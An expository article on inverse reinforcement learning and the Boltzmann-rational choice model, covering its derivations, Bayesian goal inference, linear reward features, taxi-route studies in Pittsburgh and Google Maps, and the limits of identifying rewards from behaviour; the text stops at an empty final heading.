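# Inferring goals from behaviour: the Boltzmann-rational model and the limits of linear features

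## How a Boltzmann-rational model links values to choices

Inferring goals from behaviour means working out what an agent wants from a record of what it did. Economists do this when they use commuters' trips to estimate how much people would pay to save ten minutes. Psychologists study how bystanders do it when they guess where a stranger is heading. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) call their version inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). IRL searches for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that collects a lot of a given reward.

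Inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour requires an assumption about how goals lead to actions. Most researchers use the Boltzmann-rational model, named after the Boltzmann distribution in statistical mechanics. It assumes that an agent is more likely to choose better options, and that the odds in favour of the better of two options grow exponentially with how much better it is. The model allows for mistakes, whereas if we assumed that an agent always picks its best option, a single mistake would rule out the correct goal. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call it the most common model of noisy choice in machine learning and in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human values. It is also the standard model of human choice in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), according to *Mitigating Cognitive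 Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026). In RLHF, people compare pairs of a language model's answers, and developers fit a reward to the comparisons.

Most versions also assume that the value of an option is a weighted sum of its measured properties. This assumption and the Boltzmann choice rule are separate claims about the agent, which is easy to forget because they usually appear together in one formula.

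### The vocabulary, on a walk home

In this example, the agent is a woman walking home from work. Her state is the corner she is standing on and anything else that affects her decision, such as the time of day. Her actions are the streets she can take from there, and her policy gives the probability that she takes each street from each corner. A reward function assigns a number to each state or step, such as minus one for every minute of walking, and the observer models her as pursuing the largest total. The model assigns each action a value that includes its later consequences, so a short, pleasant street that ends at a locked gate has a poor value despite its good first reward. Features are measured properties of the options, such as a street's length in minutes, its climb in metres, and whether it carries heavy traffic.

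When a choice has no later consequences, such as picking a sandwich, its value equals its immediate reward. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) so gives two versions of the choice rule, with the reward in the exponent for one-off choices and the long-run value in the exponent for choices that lead to others.

### The choice rule

Write V(a) for the value of option a. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses it with probability

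P(a) = exp(βV(a)) / Σ exp(βV(b)),

where the sum runs over every option b on offer, a included, so that the probabilities add up to one. The number β (beta) is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 every option is equally likely. As β grows, the best option takes nearly all the probability. If one route home has value −10 and the only other has −12, the walker takes the better one 62% of the time at β = 0.25, 88% at β = 1, and more than 99.99% at β = 5.

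Dividing the probability of one option by that of another cancels the sum in the denominator and leaves exp(βV(a)) / exp(βV(b)). Taking logarithms gives the identity on which nearly everything else rests:

log [P(a) / P(b)] = β [V(a) − V(b)].

The log-odds of choosing one option over another equal β times the difference in their values. Each extra unit of difference therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor, about 2.7 at β = 1. This holds however good or bad the two options are, so adding 100 to every value doesn't change the odds.

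The identity also means that the value of β depends on the unit of utility. If the observer switches from minutes to seconds, every utility difference grows sixtyfold, so β must shrink sixtyfold to yield the same behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) expresses utility in multiples of a fixed number of game tokens, which keeps the unit constant across games. Without some such convention, it is meaningless to call one agent "more rational" than another because its β is higher.

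### Why an exponential?

Many rules make better options likelier. Several lines of argument lead to this one, and they start from quite different places.

The oldest version of the model covers choices between two options. Ernst Zermelo devised it in 1928 to rate chess players from the results of an incomplete tournament, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Now called the Bradley-Terry model, it gives each item a positive strength, and the probability that item i beats item j is i's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as exp(βV) gives the Boltzmann rule for two options. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than a dozen derivations. Perhaps the simplest assumes only that odds multiply along a chain. If people prefer A to B at odds of 3 to 1, and B to C at 2 to 1, they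 should prefer A to C at 6 to 1. The log-odds then add, and they can do so for every triple only if each item has its own number and the log-odds between two items are the difference between their numbers.

In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a choice axiom that covers menus of more than two options. When some options are removed from a menu, the probabilities of the rest increase in proportion, so the odds between them stay the same. This property, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, is questionable when options resemble each other. The axiom gives every option a strength almost by definition, since its probability of being chosen from the full menu can serve as that strength. It does not specify how strength depends on value.

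The exponential form follows if we add one more requirement, that the ratio P(a)/P(b) depends only on the difference in value between a and b, through some function ψ. Pitis (2026) sets out the argument in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*. With a third option c, P(a)/P(c) must equal P(a)/P(b) times P(b)/P(c), so ψ of the sum of two value differences equals the product of ψ of each. The only increasing functions with that property are exponentials, and β is the only free constant.

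The proof needs the third option. When people only choose between two options, as in the comparisons behind RLHF, independence of irrelevant alternatives imposes no constraint, and Pitis points out that any increasing function of the value difference would satisfy it. The rule that odds multiply along a chain of options is then an extra assumption. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a rival model that uses a normal curve where Bradley and Terry's uses a logistic one. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually give very similar fits, so pairwise data seldom offer a strong reason to prefer the exponential.

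Thurstone's model belongs to a wider family called random utility models, in which the agent maximises V(a) plus a random term that differs from option to option. The distribution of the random terms determines the form of the choice probabilities. The economist Daniel McFadden built the modern theory. If the terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, whose cumulative form is exp(−exp(−βx)), the probability that option a has the highest total is exactly the Boltzmann probability. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, states that with independent, identically distributed noise, the Gumbel distribution (he calls it "Weibull") is necessary and sufficient for Luce's rule. The parameter β now measures how narrow the noise is. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.28/β, so a walker with β = 1 behaves as though she judged each route with a random error of typically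 about a minute and a quarter.

One rationale for using a Gumbel curve rather than a normal one comes from the psychology of perception, and Hamilton and colleagues trace it to Thompson and Singh in 1967. Suppose a sensation arises from many small stimuli. If the mind averages them, the result tends to a normal curve, which gives Thurstone's model. If the strongest stimulus alone determines the sensation, the result for most familiar kinds of stimulus is a Gumbel curve, which gives Bradley and Terry's model. Researchers rarely check whether this explanation holds before fitting a model to behaviour such as taxi routes.

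The last argument doesn't depend on a mechanism. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) considers an agent whose expected reward falls short of the best available by some amount ε. Many probability distributions over the options fit this description. A modeller who wants to assume nothing further picks the one with the greatest entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. Maximising entropy with the average reward held fixed makes the logarithm of each probability a constant plus a multiple of that option's value, which is the Boltzmann rule with β as the multiplier on the constraint.

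Each ε corresponds to exactly one β. For two options whose values differ by 2, an average shortfall of 0.24 gives β = 1, and a shortfall of 0.76 gives β = 0.25. A shortfall of 1, which is what flipping a coin would produce, gives β = 0. Larger shortfalls give a negative β and an agent that favours the worse option. With only two options, the average alone fixes both probabilities, so the entropy principle adds nothing. Like Luce's axiom, it matters only when there are three or more options. Hamilton and colleagues note that Luce doubted that maximum entropy had much to do with choice.

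### The agent's error or the observer's ignorance

These derivations reach the same formula but disagree about what the randomness is. *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' account of McFadden's Nobel prize, describes the difference. Psychologists such as Thurstone and Luce treat individual choice as inherently probabilistic, while McFadden treats each person's choice as deterministic and attributes the uncertainty to the analyst's lack of information about the options and the people.

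In *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pitombeira-Neto, Santos and colleagues (2021) apply the second reading to IRL, using data from 272 roadside sensors in Fortaleza, Brazil. They assume that every driver follows an optimal policy, and they object to the idea that drivers pick their next street by chance. They attribute the scatter in the data to features that drivers know about and the observer does not, and they model these features as a Gumbel term. They prove that maximum-entropy IRL, a popular method that makes better routes exponentially more probable, is a special case of their model.

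In Jeon and colleagues' argument, the shortfall ε is the agent's failing, but the way probability spreads over the worse options reflects only that the modeller declines to guess how the agent fails.

Because the formula is the same, the difference often does not matter for prediction, but it does matter to anyone who wants to help the agent. Suppose the walker takes the slower route one evening in eight. If those evenings are mistakes, a navigation app that steers her back helps her. If she had a reason that the observer could not see, such as a friend to meet or a pavement under repair, the app gets in her way. One-off choices cannot show which explanation is right. McFadden shows that a single person who draws a fresh utility function for every choice is formally equivalent to a crowd of people with fixed, differing utility functions who each choose once. Repeated choices by the same person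 help somewhat, because a fixed hidden taste would send her the same way every evening while mistakes would vary, but a hidden reason that changes daily would look just like a mistake.

Wrong turns made while learning fit neither reading well. A newcomer to the neighbourhood makes many detours in the first week and few in the tenth. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* stresses that Boltzmann rationality models an inability to optimise the true reward, not learning or exploration. To cover a learner, the paper adds the assumption that the agent's estimate of the reward converges on the truth over time.

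Pitis uses the rule differently, to prescribe how artificial agents should choose. In a chain of decisions, the value of a first step depends on what the agent will do afterwards. One convention assumes that the agent will choose perfectly from then on. The other, which Pitis derives from a set of axioms, keeps the later choices Boltzmann-rational and adds value for having options. Under this second convention, with β = 1, a corner with two onward streets each worth −10 is worth −9.31, because the formula adds the logarithm of two. Pitis describes the choice between the conventions as a design decision about whether the agent values its own ability to choose. An observer must also pick one, since the two conventions assign different values to the same step.

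### Running the rule backwards

The Boltzmann-rational model predicts choices from known values, but the observer has to infer the values from the choices, using Bayes' rule. For each candidate goal, the observer computes how probable the observed actions would be if the agent had that goal, multiplies this by how plausible the goal was beforehand (the prior), and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

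A figure stands on a line, midway between goal A on the left and goal B on the right, five steps from each. Each step has a reward of −1, and the observer considers A and B equally likely at the start. The observer scores each step by its long-run value, a variant that Jeon and colleagues mention, and assumes that the figure then takes the shortest path to its goal. If the figure wants A, a step left leaves four more steps, for a total value of −5, and a step right leaves six more, for a total of −7. The difference is 2, so at β = 1 the figure steps left with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88. If it wants B, the probability of a step left is about 0.12.

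If the figure now steps left and the prior is even, the probability that it wants A is 0.88/(0.88 + 0.12) = 0.88. The difference in value is still 2 at the next step, so a second step left has the same two likelihoods and multiplies the odds by the same factor.

| Observed steps | P(goal is A), β = 1 | P(goal is A), β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| One towards A | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Two towards A | 0.98 | 0.73 |
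| Three towards A | 0.998 | 0.82 |
| One towards A, then one back | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Throughout the table, the log-odds of A equal the prior log-odds plus 2β for every step towards A, minus 2β for every step towards B. An unequal prior changes only the starting point. If the observer had initially thought B four times as likely as A, one step towards A at β = 1 would raise the probability of A from 0.20 to 0.65.

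The table shows how much the conclusion depends on β. If the figure's true β is 0.25, an observer who assumes β = 1 will lean the right way but be 98% sure after two steps, when they should be 73% sure. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* notes that RLHF usually uses one fixed β for the general noisiness of human feedback. Its proposal amounts to reweighting observations by how faithfully they are likely to reflect what people want. In the example on the line, a lower β for a doubtful step would do this, because the step would then change the log-odds less.

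The inference also depends on the list of options the observer thinks were available. Jeon and colleagues treat switching off a robot as a choice of "off" over letting it continue, so the act is evidence that what the robot was about to do had a low reward. They warn that the observer may get such an unstated list wrong. If a wall that the observer cannot see blocks the way to B, the figure could only go left, and its step is no evidence about its goal.

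### Value as a weighted sum

With two goals the observer can work out every value by hand. With hundreds of routes, or outcomes that nobody has tried yet, the values need some structure. The usual choice is the linear value assumption:

V(a) = w · φ(a) = w₁φ₁(a) + w₂φ₂(a) + …

Here φ(a) is the list of option a's features and w is a list of weights, the same for every option. Suppose the walker's weights are −1 per minute, −0.1 per metre of climb and −2 for heavy traffic. The main road takes 10 minutes, is flat and is busy, so its value is −12. The park path takes 12 minutes, climbs 5 metres and is quiet, so its value is −12.5. At β = 1 she takes the main road 62% of the time.

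A town may have five hundred routes between two points, and estimating a separate value for each would require an enormous record of walks. Estimating three weights requires far less data, because every walk on any route is evidence about the same three numbers. People can also interpret the weights. For example, the ratio of two weights might show that a walker would go two minutes out of her way to avoid traffic. Uncertainty about β doesn't affect this ratio, because β multiplies all the weights equally.

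Most importantly, the weights also apply to options that nobody has chosen yet. If the town opens a footbridge that makes a quiet 8-minute route with a 15-metre climb, its value is −9.5, and the model predicts that the walker will use it on 88% of her trips. In an essay in *Access Magazine*, McFadden recalls making this kind of prediction for the Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) railway. Before it opened, his team surveyed San Francisco Bay Area travellers and modelled how their choices depended on attributes of each way to travel, such as cost. The team forecast that BART would carry 6.3% of work trips, while the official forecast was about 15%. The true figure in 1975 was 6.2%. However, a correct total is weak evidence for any single weight. McFadden says his team was to some extent right for the wrong reasons, since it had overestimated both people's willingness to walk to public transport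 and their use of buses once BART was running.

"Linear" here means linear in the weights. In McFadden's setup, a feature can be any numerical function of the raw measurements, such as the logarithm of the time or the product of two measurements. Whether the assumption holds therefore depends on the list of features, and adding features to the list makes the assumption weaker.

Modellers now apply the same pair of assumptions to language models. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) represents each state by the average of the language model's internal activations whenever that state comes up. It values the state as a weighted sum of those averages and scores each action by the value of the state it leads to. A Boltzmann rule turns the scores into probabilities, and the paper fits the weights to make the language model's actual actions as probable as possible. As in the walker's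 case, the method remains economical and yields predictions, but it loses most of its readability because a weight on an activation has no obvious translation into minutes or metres.

### Two assumptions that can fail separately

Suppose the walker minds traffic only after dark, when a busy road lowers a route's value by 4. Her choices follow the exponential rule exactly. The observer's features are minutes, traffic and darkness, each with its own weight. Darkness is the same for every route at any given time, so it cancels out of every value difference, and the fitted model predicts the same choices at noon and at midnight. Its traffic weight falls between 0 and −4, which is wrong at both times. The error comes from the weighted sum over those features, not from the choice rule.

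Now suppose her values are a weighted sum in which each minute lowers a route's value by 1, but she errs in a different way. On nine evenings in ten she takes the better of two routes, and on the tenth she tosses a coin. She therefore takes the better route on 95% of her trips, for log-odds of 2.94, whether it saves her one minute or twenty. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann rule with β = 1 will infer that each minute lowers a route's value by 2.94 if the routes differ by one minute, but by 0.15 if they differ by twenty, and no change to the features will fix this discrepancy.

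One way to tell the failures apart is to drop the features and fit a separate value for each option. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with artificial agents that had learned to navigate to one goal object at a time and then met unfamiliar pairs of objects. It fits a single score for each object on three quarters of the data, then tests whether the scores predict which object of a pair the agent picks more often in the remaining quarter. This test is lenient because it depends only on how the scores rank the objects, so Thurstone's model would pass it equally well with the same ranking. The paper also states a stricter condition, that log-odds add along a chain. For example, an agent that picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time should pick A over C 88% of the time. If separate scores fit the choices and a weighted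 sum of features does not, the problem is the features. If separate scores cannot fit the choices, no weighted sum that gives each option one fixed value will do better under the same choice rule.

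## Taxi routes in Pittsburgh: learning weights on road features

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) at Carnegie Mellon University combined the Boltzmann rule with the linear value assumption to work out what taxi drivers in Pittsburgh look for in a road. Their method, which shares the paper's name, models a driver as choosing among whole routes. Sixteen years later, in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) were still testing refinements of it, on a network of 200 million states.

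### Matching feature totals

The method grew out of two earlier papers. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed that the agent behaves optimally and characterised all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. These always include the function that is zero everywhere, so behaviour alone does not identify a single reward function.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a policy that does as well as the expert under the expert's own unknown reward, a more modest aim than identifying that reward. Their example was driving, where people trade off speed, following distance, lane changes and much else. They wrote that they could drive competently but could not confidently write down a reward function for driving well.

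Because value is assumed to be linear in the features, an imitator that matches a driver's feature totals also matches the driver's value, whatever the weights are. If each step of a trip is worth w · φ, the weights factor out of the sum over steps, so the whole trip is worth w · f, where f lists the trip's feature totals. *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, a companion paper by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) on the same taxi drivers, gives the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. If a mile of interstate is worth −1 and a bridge −2, the month is worth −160.3 for both the driver and an imitator with the same totals. If their totals differ, the values differ by at most the length of the weight vector times the distance between the two lists of totals.

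Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds such an imitator iteratively. At each step, it picks the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It stops when no weights leave more than a negligible margin. Choosing one of the collected policies at random at the start of each trip, with suitable probabilities, then reproduces the expert's totals almost exactly. The number of demonstrations their proof requires depends on the number of features, not the number of states, which matters a great deal on a road network.

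They also considered true rewards that are not quite a weighted sum. If the reward differs from a weighted sum by at most a small amount in any state, the imitator's shortfall grows only in proportion to that amount. The guarantee is therefore still useful when the feature list is slightly wrong, but it is of little use when an important feature is missing.

### From totals to probabilities

Very different routes can produce the same totals. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* points out that a model could match the driver's totals for the month by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip but one, and on that one driving in circles for 136 miles and crossing 12 bridges. To settle on one distribution over routes, Ziebart and colleagues used the principle of maximum entropy, choosing the most spread-out distribution whose average feature totals match the driver's.

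The derivation resembles Jeon and colleagues' argument for the Boltzmann rule, except that it holds the average of every feature fixed instead of the average reward. Each feature gets its own multiplier θₖ. Setting the derivative of the entropy plus the multiplied constraints to zero makes the logarithm of each route's probability equal to θ · f(route) plus a constant, so

P(route) = exp(θ · f(route)) / Z,

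where Z is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all routes to the destination. This is the Boltzmann rule with whole routes as the options and a weighted sum as their value. The multipliers θ are the weights w multiplied by β, and the data cannot separate the two.

To fit the weights, the modeller makes the observed routes as probable as possible. The log-probability of one observed route is θ · f(route) − log Z. The derivative of log Z with respect to a weight is the model's expected total for that feature, so the slope of the average log-probability is

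observed feature totals − expected feature totals.

Suppose a driver can reach a hotel by two routes that are identical except that one has two left turns and the other has none. She takes the one without left turns on three trips out of four, so she averages half a left turn per trip. With a weight of zero on left turns, the model gives the two routes equal probability and averages one left turn per trip. The slope of the log-probability per trip is her average minus the model's, or −0.5, so the weight should fall. It settles at −0.55, where the model favors the route without left turns by three to one and its average matches hers. The same procedure works with many features. When each turn leads to a known road, the log-probability has no false peaks, so climbing the slope reaches the best fit.

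### Adding up routes without listing them

The expected totals are averages over every possible route, and the number of routes grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing the routes by working backwards from the destination and then forwards from the origin.

In a small example, a driver wants to get from A to B. One road runs directly from A to B at a cost of 3. Another runs from A to a fork at a cost of 1, and two roads lead from the fork to B, each at a cost of 2. All three routes therefore have a total cost of 3.

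The backward pass computes a number Z for each junction, the total weight of all routes from there to B. At B itself, Z is 1. Each road out of a junction adds exp(−cost) times the Z of the junction it leads to. Two roads of cost 2 lead from the fork to B, so the fork's Z is 2 × exp(−2), or 0.27. From A, the road to the fork contributes exp(−1) × 0.27, which is 0.10, and the direct road contributes exp(−3), which is 0.05. The probability of each turn is its share of the total, so the driver heads for the fork two times in three.

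The forward pass then sends one imaginary trip out from A and divides it according to these shares. Two thirds of the trip reaches the fork and splits evenly, so each of the three routes carries one third. The modeller multiplies the expected traffic on each road by that road's features, adds up the results to get the expected totals, and uses their difference from the observed totals to adjust the weights. The two passes repeat after every adjustment.

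Real road networks have loops, which can make Z infinite. If every junction has three exits and every road costs 1, each extra road triples the number of routes but divides the weight of each by only about 2.7, so the sum grows without limit. Barnes and colleagues proved exactly when this happens. In practice, they saw it as sudden spikes during training, typically when the learned costs were close to zero.

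### Whole routes or one turn at a time

Earlier probabilistic methods applied the Boltzmann rule to each turn separately, valuing a turn by the best route available after it. In the example, the best routes after the two turns at A are equally good, so drivers take each turn half the time. Drivers who go to the fork split evenly again, so the direct route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each, although all three are equally good. Ziebart and colleagues use a diagram with this pattern to explain the difference between the two models, and they note that the action-based probabilities would change for the return trip from B to A.

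The action-based model compares a route only with the alternatives at each junction along it, so it gives too much probability to routes with few forks. The best route may not be the most likely one. If the direct road had a cost of 3.3 instead of 3, the action-based model would assign 43% of trips to it and 29% to each of the better routes. The path-based model would assign 27% and 36%.

However, the path-based model doesn't require a driver to survey every route before setting off, because the backward pass turns it into a rule for choosing each turn. This rule differs from the action-based one only in how it values what comes next. The action-based model treats later choices as perfect and the path-based model treats them as noisy, which are the two conventions that Pitis distinguishes. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of research on travel behaviour,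 shows that transport economists' "recursive logit" model of route choice uses the same recursion as the path-based model.

An extra route may not warrant a full extra share, particularly if the two roads from the fork only pass on either side of the same block.

### Twenty-five cab drivers

Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model to GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. The drivers' experience ranged from one month to 40 years. The map of the Pittsburgh area had over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 transitions between them. After matching the GPS points to roads, the researchers split the records into about 13,000 trips wherever a cab had stopped for long enough. This method is rough for taxis because dropping off a passenger can look like waiting at a red light. The researchers discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too circular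 or too noisy, trained the model on a fifth of the rest and tested it on the remaining 7,403.

The researchers described each route by 22 features: the miles it covers on each category of road, by type, speed and number of lanes, and the number of times it goes straight or makes each kind of turn. They used one set of weights for all drivers and destinations, so the model assumes that a mile of interstate adds the same amount to any route's score, regardless of the driver or the time of day. To save computing time, they compared each observed route only with a limited set of reasonably good ones.

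The test gave each model the start and end of a trip and asked for the route.

| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log-probability of the actual route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest estimated time | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, likeliest route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest route under its weights | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
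| Maximum entropy (path-based) | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum-margin method looks for weights that make the observed route better than every alternative by a clear margin. When drivers make mistakes, such weights may not exist, so the method works poorly. The maximum-entropy model did better than all the others on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant.

Most of the improvement in matched distance came from learning the weights. The best action-based model matched 5.4 percentage points more of the distance than the travel-time baseline, and applying the choice rule to whole routes instead of single turns added one more point. The choice rule had a larger effect on the probabilities. The path-based model's average log-probability was 1.06 higher than the action-based model's, so it typically made the actual route nearly three times as likely.

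The same model can be used to infer where a cab is going. For each possible destination, the observer divides the total weight of routes there from the cab's current position by the total weight of routes there from its starting point, then multiplies by the prior. The ratio is high when the trip so far has been an efficient start towards that destination. In one of Ziebart and colleagues' examples, a cab's westward route makes three destinations in the east very unlikely, and the choice between the other two depends mostly on the prior. On 1,881 trips in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, the model's best guess was off by 6.7 km on average after a tenth of the trip and 3.3 km after nine tenths. The best versions of an earlier system, based only on the assumption that drivers head efficiently towards their destination, were off by 7.7 and 3.7 km.

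### Rush hour as a feature

A fixed weight for interstates poorly describes anyone who avoids them at rush hour. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* asked 21 students who drove regularly in the city to choose among labelled routes in six situations, such as the morning rush hour and just after snowfall. For the most familiar pair of endpoints, only six students chose the same route in all six situations. Adding the time of day as a separate feature would not help, just as adding darkness did not help in the example of the woman walking home.

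The paper instead adds joint features, such as interstate miles driven during the morning rush hour, so the model is still a weighted sum but can give the interstate different weights at different times. It also adds traffic reports and a separate feature for every road segment, to account for whatever the map leaves out. The contextual features raised accuracy in predicting the driver's next turn from 91.0% to 93.2%. The best models based on counting past turns reached about 86%.

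With all these features, the model matched 82.6% of route distance and almost fully matched 61.0% of trips. Some of the gain over the original model's 78.79% and 52.98% may come from more training data, since the companion paper trained on 80% of the trips, up from 20%. But the results on turns suggest that at least part of the original model's error came from its choice of features. Adding features can also lead the model to memorise the training routes, so the paper penalises large weights.

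### Good routes from doubtful weights

The fitted weights don't necessarily measure what the drivers value. They appear to because Ziebart and colleagues expressed them in seconds, setting the weight on interstate driving to match travel time at 65 miles per hour. One weight is a penalty of 1.4 seconds for every road segment, whatever its length, which discourages routes made up of many short roads. Drivers presumably don't care about the boundaries between segments on a digital map, so the penalty probably stands in for something else, such as junctions or the effort of remembering a complicated route.

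A model can predict routes well even if its weights aren't the drivers' true ones. Abbeel and Ng showed that an imitator whose feature totals match the driver's does as well as the driver whatever the true weights are, so their result isn't evidence for any particular set. The features also overlap. Interstates tend to be fast and wide, so shifting some weight from road type to speed or number of lanes might leave the predicted routes almost unchanged. And the weights were fitted to 25 drivers together, so they may not describe any one of them.

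Another problem is that the observer can't see all the reasons for a route. Tran and colleagues give the example of a traveller who bypasses a toll road. She might dislike the toll, but she might equally have a child to drop off at school or not know about the road. The road might have been congested, or the GPS record might have a gap. A sufficiently flexible reward function can fit the route whichever explanation is true. For a taxi, another possible explanation is that the passenger asked for the detour.

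This matters to a planner who wants to use the weights to estimate how much drivers would gain from a new road, but not much to a navigation company that only wants to suggest routes cabbies would take.

### What non-linear rewards have added

Later researchers replaced the weighted sum with neural networks, which can learn interactions missing from the feature list. Zhao and Liang (2022), in *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, tried this on 24,470 taxi trips in a part of Shanghai with 712 road links. They left out trips of fewer than 15 links because about 80% of those followed the shortest path and all the models did about equally well on them. In their main model, one network generates routes while another learns a reward by distinguishing generated routes from real ones. This model predicted drivers' routes significantly better than the linear models,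 even for destinations absent from the training data.

The new model's better results may not be due to non-linear rewards alone, because it differed from the linear models in several ways at once. For example, its reward for each step could depend on the destination, through features such as the remaining distance, whereas in recursive logit the reward for a step is the same wherever the driver is going. When Zhao and Liang removed the destination features, the model did far worse, and its simulated drivers often went round in loops. This is better evidence about the training method than about Shanghai's drivers, because the method has no planner to work out which roads lead to the destination and so needs those features to find its way.

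The same paper also makes a more controlled comparison. Zhao and Liang took a standard linear model that chooses among complete routes and replaced its weighted sum with a neural network, keeping the same features and candidate routes. The two models performed about equally well, even though the network could combine a route's totals in any way and did not have to be additive. However, both models chose from only the five shortest paths for each trip, which limited how much any reward function could improve the predictions. Zhao and Liang also suggest that a richer set of features might change the result.

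Information about the driver also helped. When Zhao and Liang let the main model learn a description of each of the 50 drivers with the most trips from the data, the share of links it got wrong fell from about 24.5% to 22.3%. Part of the error therefore came from using the same reward for every driver.

Barnes and colleagues made by far the largest comparison, with 110 million training routes from Google Maps users. They compared reward functions in nine metropolitan areas, from Syracuse to Kolkata. They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the driver's route exactly, so their percentages are not comparable with those from Pittsburgh. The learned rewards in this table all use the maximum-entropy choice rule.

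| Reward function | Exact matches, driving | Average negative log-probability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest predicted time | 40.3% | – |
| Time plus hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | – |
| Weighted sum of road features | 45.2% | 4.4 |
| Neural network | 45.4% | 3.7 |
| Separate weight for every road segment | 49.2% | 26.7 |
| Neural network plus separate weights | 50.1% | 2.9 |

The neural network alone gained only 0.2 percentage points over the weighted sum, while giving every road segment its own weight gained four. That second model is still linear, since each segment is another feature that a route either includes or doesn't. On this evidence, the weighted sum did rather well at picking the best route, and the more serious weakness was that the feature list left out much of what distinguishes one road from another.

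The network helped more with probabilities. It assigned the actual route about twice the probability, on average, that the weighted sum did, while the separate weights alone did very badly on this measure. Combining the network with the separate weights gave the best result on both measures. Non-linearity therefore adds less when recommending a single route than when producing a believable spread of routes, which an observer needs to infer destinations with Bayes' rule.

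The choice rule made little difference to the recommended routes. With a weighted sum, the action-based model matched 45.24% of routes and the path-based model 45.21%. A hybrid that treats the next ten steps as noisy and later steps as optimal matched 45.5%. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may also consider many routes over a short distance and approximate beyond it. The action-based model scored better than the path-based model on log-probability (3.9 against 4.4, where lower is better), the reverse of the Pittsburgh result.

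A drawback of separate weights is that a weight learned for one street gives no information about any other street, including a new one. Many of these weights also clearly don't represent preferences. In Nottingham, for example, Google's map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. The model corrected for this mistake by learning a large positive reward for the segment with the gate.

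Even the ordinary features transfer imperfectly between cities. A reward function trained in Barcelona was 9.1% less accurate in Syracuse than one trained there, although the Syracuse one was almost as accurate in Barcelona as the local one. The data are also biased. Google recorded the trips while people were using its navigation, so many drivers may have been following routes that its earlier software had recommended.

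Tran and colleagues, whose review covers work up to August 2026, propose a compromise in which the reward would be a weighted sum of the features that planners care about, such as time and cost, plus a neural network that captures what remains. The modeller would restrict the network so that it doesn't capture effects that the weights are meant to represent. This would keep the weights readable while allowing for interactions between features, but interpreting the weights as values would still require assumptions about what the observer has left out.

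A stronger test would check whether the learned reward still predicts drivers' routes after the roads change. McFadden's team did a similar test when it forecast the use of a railway that had not yet opened. Tran and colleagues found little evidence of this kind for learned rewards. Zhao and Liang simulated closing one road in Shanghai, and their model rerouted the simulated drivers plausibly, but they had no data on real drivers facing the same closure.

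## What a Boltzmann-rational agent's choices cannot reveal

Some of the doubts about the taxi drivers' weights came from limited or messy data. Others would remain even if every driver were exactly Boltzmann-rational and the observer recorded an unlimited number of trips. The observer would then know the drivers' policy exactly, but infinitely many reward functions would produce that policy.

The log-odds of two actions in the same state equal β times the difference in their long-run values, so the policy determines only the value differences within each state. Rawat and Rust (2026) compare the number of unknowns with the number of facts in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the economic and machine-learning literatures. In a town with 100 corners and three exits from each, a reward function has 300 unknowns, one for each exit. The policy supplies only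 200 independent ratios, which leaves one unknown undetermined for every corner.

### Strong preferences or careful choices

An observer can't distinguish a careful person with mild preferences from a careless person with strong ones from choices alone. A woman choosing between routes worth −10 and −12 at β = 1 behaves like one choosing between routes worth −20 and −24 at β = 0.5, because β times the difference is 2 in both cases. The same holds over a whole journey, because doubling every reward doubles every long-run value, and halving β cancels the change.

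Fixing the unit of value settles this for a single person, but not for comparisons between people. Suppose Ann picks a quiet street over an equally long busy one 88% of the time, and Ben 62% of the time. Ann's log-odds are about four times Ben's, so a planner might conclude that she minds traffic four times as much. But Ben might mind it just as much and make more mistakes. Measuring both preferences in minutes helps only if a minute matters equally to both people.

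### A bonus that cancels out

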